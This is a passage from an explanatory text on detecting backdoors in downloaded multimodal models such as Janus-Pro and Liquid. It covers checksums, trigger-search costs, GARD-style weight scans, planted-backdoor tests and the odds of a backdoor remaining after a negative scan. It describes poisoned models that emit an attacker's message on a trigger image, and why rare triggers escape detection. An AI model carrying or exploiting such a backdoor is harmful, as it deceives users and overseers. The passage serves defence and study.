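GARD has a different gap. It looks for pictures whose vectors end up in the wrong place, so it can miss a backdoor that responds to a picture the encoder represents correctly. When a poisoned Janus-Pro is shown an anarchy symbol and writes the attacker's message, the encoder may be representing the symbol correctly. The fault would then be in how the language model responds to the symbol, and repairing the encoder would not remove it.

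### Checking a downloaded model

The easiest check is to verify where the file came from. If the model is a copy of someone else's, as in the 2023 scenario, a user can download the original and compare checksums, which are short codes computed from the files. If the copy is supposed to be identical but the checksums differ, the file has changed. A match shows only that nobody altered the file after its release. If someone openly fine-tuned the copy, the weights will differ anyway, but the original can still serve as the comparison model for Δ<sub>*T*</sub>.

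Testing on ordinary inputs can find a trigger that is a common word. In the image-search experiment, for example, "flower" appeared in 0.41% of the training examples. A test set of 1,000 similar inputs would contain it about four times on average, and would include it at least once with a probability of

$$1-(1-0.0041)^{1000} \approx 98\%.$$

The tester would still have to notice that something was wrong with a handful of answers. A rare string would almost certainly not appear in the test set, however large it was.

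Trying every possible trigger quickly becomes impractical. Liquid's language model started with 256,000 vocabulary entries, so a tester could in principle test each one in its own prompt, but those entries form about 65.5 billion ordered pairs. The result may also depend on the task, the trigger's position and whether there is a picture, so even a complete search of single tokens would need many prompts per token.

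A more promising scan uses the weights to search for inputs that disturb the model, as GARD does. If one answer gains far more than the others across many unrelated pictures, it deserves a closer look. This worked on the two encoders that Wang, Cai and colleagues examined this way, but the scan requires a list of possible answers. For free text, a tester could compile a list of likely targets, such as refusals, links and brand names, but the scan would miss any target not on it.

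Before trusting a scan that finds nothing, the user should run it on copies of the model in which they have planted backdoors. These should include a text trigger, a small patch and a change to the whole picture, each tested alone, and at least one target that appears in a generated picture. If the scan misses one of these, finding nothing in the original model is only weak evidence that it has no backdoor of that kind.

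Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of models from some source have a backdoor, and that a scan detects 80% of them and raises a false alarm for 5% of clean models. After a negative result, the probability of a backdoor is

$$\frac{0.02\times0.20}{0.02\times0.20+0.98\times0.95}\approx0.4\%.$$

If the scan detects only 10% of the backdoors that attackers really use, the result is 1.9%, almost the same as before the scan. Such a low detection rate is quite possible for a unified model, because the published detection and repair rates were measured on other kinds of model and mostly with well-known triggers.

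A precautionary repair has the same limitation, because a user who never found a trigger can't check whether the repair worked. A negative result applies only to the weights the user tested. Some backdoors become active only after clean fine-tuning, so the user should repeat the scan on the fine-tuned model, with the new task's instruction and permitted answers.
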